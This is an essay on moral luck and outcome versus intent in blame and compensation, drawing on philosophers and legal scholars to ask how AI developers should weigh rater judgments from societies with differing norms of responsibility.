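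Suppose two drivers for the same company each forget the handbrake, but only one van rolls into a parked car. Their managers separately ask a chatbot for a suitable penalty. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 would probably have judged the driver whose van hit the car both more blameworthy and more negligent, though both drivers made the same mistake. Putting both cases in one conversation would have reduced the gap in negligence, but GPT-4 would still have recommended a harsher punishment for that driver. To check whether the outcome affects a current model's advice, a manager can describe the mistake and ask for a penalty, then mention the damage and see whether the penalty changes.

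The company might want the damage to count, and many people would agree. But if it operates in several countries, its managers should know whether the penalty comes from company policy or from the chatbot. The word "discipline" also steers the answer towards punishment. If a manager in Yokohama asks what the driver should do now, the chatbot might suggest that he apologise to the car's owner, but if the manager asks how to discipline him, it might draft a written warning.

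## Whether differing norms of responsibility deserve equal weight

Suppose raters in one country want a harsher penalty for a driver whose van hit a parked car than for a colleague who made the same mistake but hit nothing, while raters in another country want the same penalty for both. A developer needs a reason to count the two groups equally. One group may be mistaken, or each may be right about its own society. Philosophers have debated almost the same case since the 1970s.

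### Two truck drivers

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) describes a truck driver who runs over a child after neglecting to have his brakes checked. If no child had run out, he would have blamed himself only slightly for the neglect. He is equally negligent either way, and he has no control over where children run.

Nagel's driver, like Cushman's two drunk drivers, raises the puzzle of moral luck. The belief that he is more to blame because a child died conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. This principle holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on things they control. If it is right, raters who add blame for a bad outcome are making a mistake, however many of them there are. Nagel is drawn to the principle, and writes that strict liability "may have its legal uses but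 seems irrational as a moral position".

Nagel thinks the Control Principle, which says people should be judged only for what they control, leaves almost nothing to judge if applied consistently. People don't choose their temperaments or the situations that test them. A man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly if he had moved to Argentina in 1930. Even people's decisions have causes they didn't control. Nagel offers no solution. His argument makes it awkward to use the principle only against raters who give more weight to outcomes, because raters who give more weight to intent also condemn people for spite or cowardice they may not have chosen.

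One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, is that someone whose harmful plan succeeds is responsible for more things than someone whose identical plan fails, but is no more to blame. Experiments by Kneer and Machery suggest that many people would agree. Participants who compared two agents differing only in their luck tended to blame them equally. Those who read about only one agent blamed him more when the outcome was bad, almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent. A developer who shows raters one case at a time may therefore record judgments that some of them would withdraw after seeing a case that differed only in luck.

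### What a blameless person may owe

Bernard Williams, in an essay reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, considers a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams says the driver will feel "agent-regret", which a passenger in the cab won't, and may want to make amends. Other people should comfort him, but they would wonder about a driver who got over it too easily. Williams adds that someone can accept a duty to compensate without this feeling, perhaps because he thinks it unfair for the victim to bear the loss when the person who caused it could.

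In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) returns to the negligent drivers and agrees that equal fault deserves equal blame. She imagines the driver who killed the child reasoning that thousands of others neglect their brakes, so he is no worse than they are. What he says may be true, but it is still appalling. Wolf thinks he lacks a virtue that has no name, a readiness to take more responsibility for the effects of one's actions than an impartial observer would assign. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it is unclear that she was at fault. If a bystander made the same offer, it might seem generous but slightly puzzling.

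Critics have challenged this position in the debate over moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore objects that if the unlucky driver ought to blame himself more, there is no good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. Wolf answers that no exact amount of self-blame matches a given fault, so how much a person blames himself can reasonably depend partly on what he caused.

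Wolf's view also changes how to test a chatbot for bias between the motorbike's owner and his cousin. If the chatbot tells each man that he is in the right, it is probably flattering whoever asks. But a chatbot that followed Wolf might advise the cousin to offer the cost of the repair, and remind the owner that his cousin took care and had bad luck. Its answers would also differ, but each man would hear something in the other's favor.

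Honoré (1998) makes a stronger claim, that responsibility for accidents is an obligation and not only a virtue. In his lecture *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, he says that someone who unavoidably trips another person isn't to blame, but owes him an apology and should help him up and take him for treatment if necessary. Parents should similarly pay for a window their children break. Honoré argues that treating people as responsible for what they do encourages good behaviour and gives each person an identity, since a life history consists largely of what someone has achieved and failed at.

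Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, attributes a further argument from consistency to Honoré and the political theorist David Miller. People take credit for successes that they owe partly to talent and luck, so they should accept the consequences of their bad luck too. This arrangement is worse for some people than for others. Miller expects an exceptionally clumsy person, for example, to know her limits and stay out of a shop full of cut glass, but she can't avoid every place where she might break something.

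None of this justifies punishing the blameless person. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, asks how people should act given their own connection to an outcome, not how others should treat them because of it. On that approach, the cousin can have a reason to pay even if nobody has a reason to condemn him.

### The practical case for ignoring intent

Someone who accepts the Control Principle can still support a rule that ignores intent, because the rule may work better than the alternatives. Intent is hard to prove, and Zellentin points out that asking whoever caused an accident to pay avoids invasive investigations into whether they were careful enough. Kupfer and colleagues note that for minor building and traffic offences, gathering evidence about the offender's state of mind would cost a lot compared with the fine.

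Judges may also weigh that evidence unfairly. Kupfer and colleagues describe an American experiment in which strong partisans gave less weight to an excuse, such as an accident or self-defence, when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. A rule that allows no excuses at least gives judges fewer chances to favour their own side.

Victims need repair whatever the other person intended. If neither side was at fault and they have no insurance, one of them must still bear the loss, and Zellentin thinks it fairer for the person who caused it to pay. Strict liability can also place the burden on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Many American and British jurisdictions used to excuse a dog's owner for the first bite, because the owner had no reason to know the dog was dangerous, but many now hold owners liable from the start.

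A fixed payment can help prevent a feud, as Curtin and colleagues argued. Barrett and Saxe suggest that when both parties are valued members of the same group, paying compensation without deciding who was to blame may be the best way to restore peace.

Gardner (2001) argues in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* that strict liability doesn't require endless precautions, although it does make people pay when sensible precautions fail. This answers the legal theorist Alan Brudner's objection that strict liability would force people to take such extreme care of others that their own interests would count for nothing. According to Gardner, negligence law creates a duty to try to avoid harm, while strict liability creates a duty to succeed. A drunk driver who happens to miss everyone has met the duty to succeed, and a very careful person who injures someone has not. Beyond some point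 extra care doesn't help, and an overcautious driver can be dangerous.

Rules based on fault don't remove luck either. In *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, Keating cites a 1970 American government study of "good" drivers in Washington, those without an accident in the previous five years. They made an average of at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. If that is right, the drivers courts find negligent are often just those whose ordinary errors happened to hurt someone.

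A more serious objection concerns fair warning. *Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a dissertation on product liability, argues that the law fails to respect people as choosing beings when they can't predict whether they will be liable. Zellentin similarly argues that the benefits of a strict liability custom to everyone can justify it only if the rule was already in place and those affected knew about it. The two cousins come from different countries, so the owner may have lent the motorbike under a rule that borrowers always pay, while his cousin borrowed it under a rule that careful borrowers don't. In that case, neither custom binds them both. Zellentin thinks that causing a loss can sometimes create a duty to repair it even without an established custom, so the cousin may still owe something, but the owner can't prove it just by describing what people do at home.

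### Punishing the innocent

These reasons support payments much better than they support punishment. The law partly reflects this, since according to Kupfer and colleagues, it more often requires proof of a guilty mind when the penalty is severe. But in parts of the United States, the felony murder rule can make someone guilty of murder for a death he didn't intend, if it happened during another serious crime. An argument against punishing people without regard to intent therefore applies to some American law as well as to village custom.

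Blood revenge is the hardest case for treating all norms of responsibility equally. In many societies that practise it, Barrett and Saxe report, the victim's family may take revenge whether the killing was deliberate, accidental or in self-defence. Relatives who knew nothing about the original offence can become involved too. Suppose a man kills someone by accident, and the victim's family kills the man's brother in return. The brother didn't intend the death, cause it or have any chance to prevent it. Killing him is wrong under the Control Principle, and also under the main arguments for outcome responsibility, because the death didn't result from anything he did. Honoré does allow that societies can impose family responsibilities on people, but making a parent pay for a window their child broke is far less severe than killing a man for his brother's accident.

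Even if the threat to relatives saves lives by making families restrain their most violent members, that shows only that the practice is useful to other people. Requiring the family to pay compensation would also encourage restraint, without killing anyone. A defender might also argue that outsiders see separate individuals where local people see one family. Some local people may see it that way, but the brother, whose life is at stake, might not.

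### Informants, witnesses and voters

Whether the disagreement between raters has a right answer is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Each of the main positions gives the developer a different reason for asking raters anything:

| Position | What a rater provides | Whose ratings should count most |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism | Information about a society's norms | People who know the norms of the society concerned |
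| Objectivism | Testimony about what is right | People who judge reliably and independently |
| Moral uncertainty | Evidence for or against several views | People whose judgments should most change the developer's confidence |
| Equal say for those affected | A vote | Everyone whom the model's answers affect, equally |

Moral relativists hold that what is right depends on a society's own standards. On this view, raters who put more weight on intent and raters who put more weight on outcome can both be right about their own societies. A dispute within one society should be judged by that society's norms, and foreign raters' judgments should get no weight. Even local raters' judgments matter only as evidence of those norms, so ten people who know the custom well could be more useful than a thousand who don't. If the dispute is between people from different societies, relativism alone doesn't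 determine whose standards apply.

For a relativist, "respect all norms equally" is itself a norm that binds only the societies that accept it. Relativism therefore does not require every society to respect all norms equally, although some people think it does. A society that believed in spreading its own morality would do right, by its own standards, to train a global model on its own raters alone.

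Objectivists hold that some moral questions have answers that don't depend on what any society thinks. For them, raters are more like witnesses. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a reason to count many of them. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. But the best weights are equal only if all the raters are equally reliable. With two possible answers, a rater who is right with probability p should get this weight:

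weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

The weight is 0.41 for a rater who is right 60% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so the better judge should count about twice as much. But nobody can measure how often a rater is right about the motorbike case without already knowing the answer. Raters who learned the same rule from the same schools or preachers are also far from independent, so a million of them may add little information beyond the first few hundred.

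A developer who can't tell which raters are more reliable might reasonably weight their views equally. She must still decide whether to give equal weight to each person, each country or each moral tradition, and that choice can change which answer wins. Even if moral questions have objectively correct answers, Western raters aren't automatically more likely to know them. People who feel bound to repair accidental harm may have noticed a real duty that others overlook.

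A developer may also be unsure which moral view is correct. Suppose she is 70% confident that a blameless borrower owes nothing, and 30% confident that causing a loss creates a debt. If there is no debt, answer C, which asks the cousin to pay for the repair, wrongs him by 2 units. If there is a debt, answer A, which excuses him, wrongs the owner by 6. The expected wrong is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for C and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for A, so she should choose C even though she thinks it is probably mistaken. If C wronged the cousin by 3 units, she should choose A. Comparing wrongs across moral theories is at least as difficult as comparing scores across groups of raters.

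The 70% in this example is her confidence in a view, which may differ from the share of raters who hold it. Ratings can change her confidence, but not always by much. If she is nearly certain that killing the innocent brother is wrong, moral uncertainty is no reason for her to give the opposing view equal weight.

An argument for giving these norms equal weight requires a premise about fairness or legitimacy, meaning what gives someone the right to decide for others. One is that people who must live with a powerful system's judgments should have an equal say in them, because no company has the authority to settle moral disputes for everybody. This premise doesn't depend on relativism, since a citizen can think her neighbours are wrong about a tax and still accept that their votes count as much as hers.

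The premise supports equal weight for each affected person, including people who will never rate an answer, rather than for each rating. Giving countries equal weight would require another premise, such as that peoples should deal with one another as equals whatever their size. Most defenders of democracy also think some rights are not open to a vote, so a majority of raters couldn't make it right to kill the brother.

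### Cases that separating blame from repair won't settle

Answer C, which separates blame from repair, might settle much of the conflict between raters, but it isn't neutral. It follows Honoré, and people who believe that no one owes anything unless they were at fault will object that it makes the cousin repair harm caused by bad luck.

Separating punishment from repair doesn't help with failed attempts, because there is nothing to repair and the disagreement is about punishment itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked why a criminal should be punished less just because the harm he intended didn't happen. American law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, while the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, prescribes the same punishment for at least some attempts and completed crimes.

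The two sides may also disagree about whether an accident was blameless. Barrett and Saxe note that American courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether it is negligent to omit a precaution that few people take. People who believe that an accident reveals an earlier sin, as in some Igbo communities, won't accept that the cousin is blameless.

Repair can be as harsh as punishment. If the motorbike cost a year's wages, paying for it could hurt the cousin more than a fine would. Wolf says taking responsibility means offering the right amount, but she doesn't say how much that is. Insurance can spread the cost, though many borrowers have none.

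Repairing one harm can also wrong someone else. When the Suku handed over two slaves for a killing, they wronged those two people, even though the transfer was meant as compensation. Some families don't want compensation at all, because they think only revenge or a confession can settle a death.

### Global answers and local customs

Critics of relying on a few global models fear moral homogenisation, in which people everywhere come to share one moral view because they get advice from the same systems. For example, if enough tenants hear from a chatbot that they owe nothing for a flood that wasn't their fault, a local habit of paying for a neighbour's damaged ceiling could fade without anybody having argued against it. Such habits depend on reciprocity, so someone who paid for last year's accident will feel cheated if others refuse to pay for the next one because of a chatbot's advice.

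Homogenisation should worry objectivists too. Moral traditions that developed separately can be checked against one another, like the accounts of independent witnesses. If people in all of these traditions learn from the same model, their later agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

The studies by Farid and colleagues and by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that models lean towards English speakers' judgments and seldom express traditional values. But they measured what models write, not whether users' norms have changed as a result.

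Other critics fear that deferring to local norms will entrench injustice. Suppose a young man's uncle has killed someone by accident, and the elders tell the young man to give up his land as part of the compensation. If he consults a model that simply follows local ratings, he will get the answer that he owes the land. That seemingly impartial answer adds to the pressure he already faces, and the model may go on repeating a norm that his own generation is starting to reject. The change in the rules on dog bites shows how much ideas about liability can change within one legal tradition.

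The arguments for strict liability help distinguish these cases. They are strongest when everyone knew the rule beforehand, the rule applies to all parties alike, and the person who must pay caused the harm and can afford to pay. The tenant's custom could meet all four conditions, so a model has good reason to explain and support it. The young man, however, didn't cause the death, and losing his land might ruin him. A model could explain the custom and the law to him, warn him that refusing might be dangerous, and still tell him that he did nothing wrong.

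These conditions come mostly from Western writers, and someone who sees the family as a single party would reject the condition about who caused the harm. But the conditions allow for people owing a great deal for accidents, so they don't simply impose a norm that gives weight to intent.

### Dissenters

Developers who want to respect a culture's norms have to decide whom to ask. Officials and elders may know the rules best, but they may also benefit from them. Paid online raters are easier to reach, but they tend to be better connected than their neighbours. An anthropologist may understand a custom well without having the right to speak for the people who live under it.

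An average can also hide who objects. Suppose 80 older raters and 20 young ones judge the rule that took the young man's land, and the rule usually penalizes young men. If 75% of the older raters and 25% of the young ones approve, overall approval is 65%. A developer might then write that people in this country accept the rule, although most of those it usually penalizes don't.

The people who pay have an interest in objecting, just as victims' families have an interest in approving. Chinese participants in the experiments by Li and colleagues gave outcomes more weight when they imagined themselves as the victim. Developers could therefore ask each rater to judge the same case from both positions. If raters still support the rule when they imagine having to pay, that is better evidence that people accept it.

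Developers could also ask raters separately what people in their community would expect and what they themselves think should happen, since a single rating mixes the two. If nearly everyone describes the same custom but many would change it, a model's answers can include both facts. Dissenters may need anonymity to answer honestly, especially where elders or officials could punish them. In a small community, a rater's age, sex and religion may be enough to identify her, so publishing the details that researchers need to find dissenters could also expose them.
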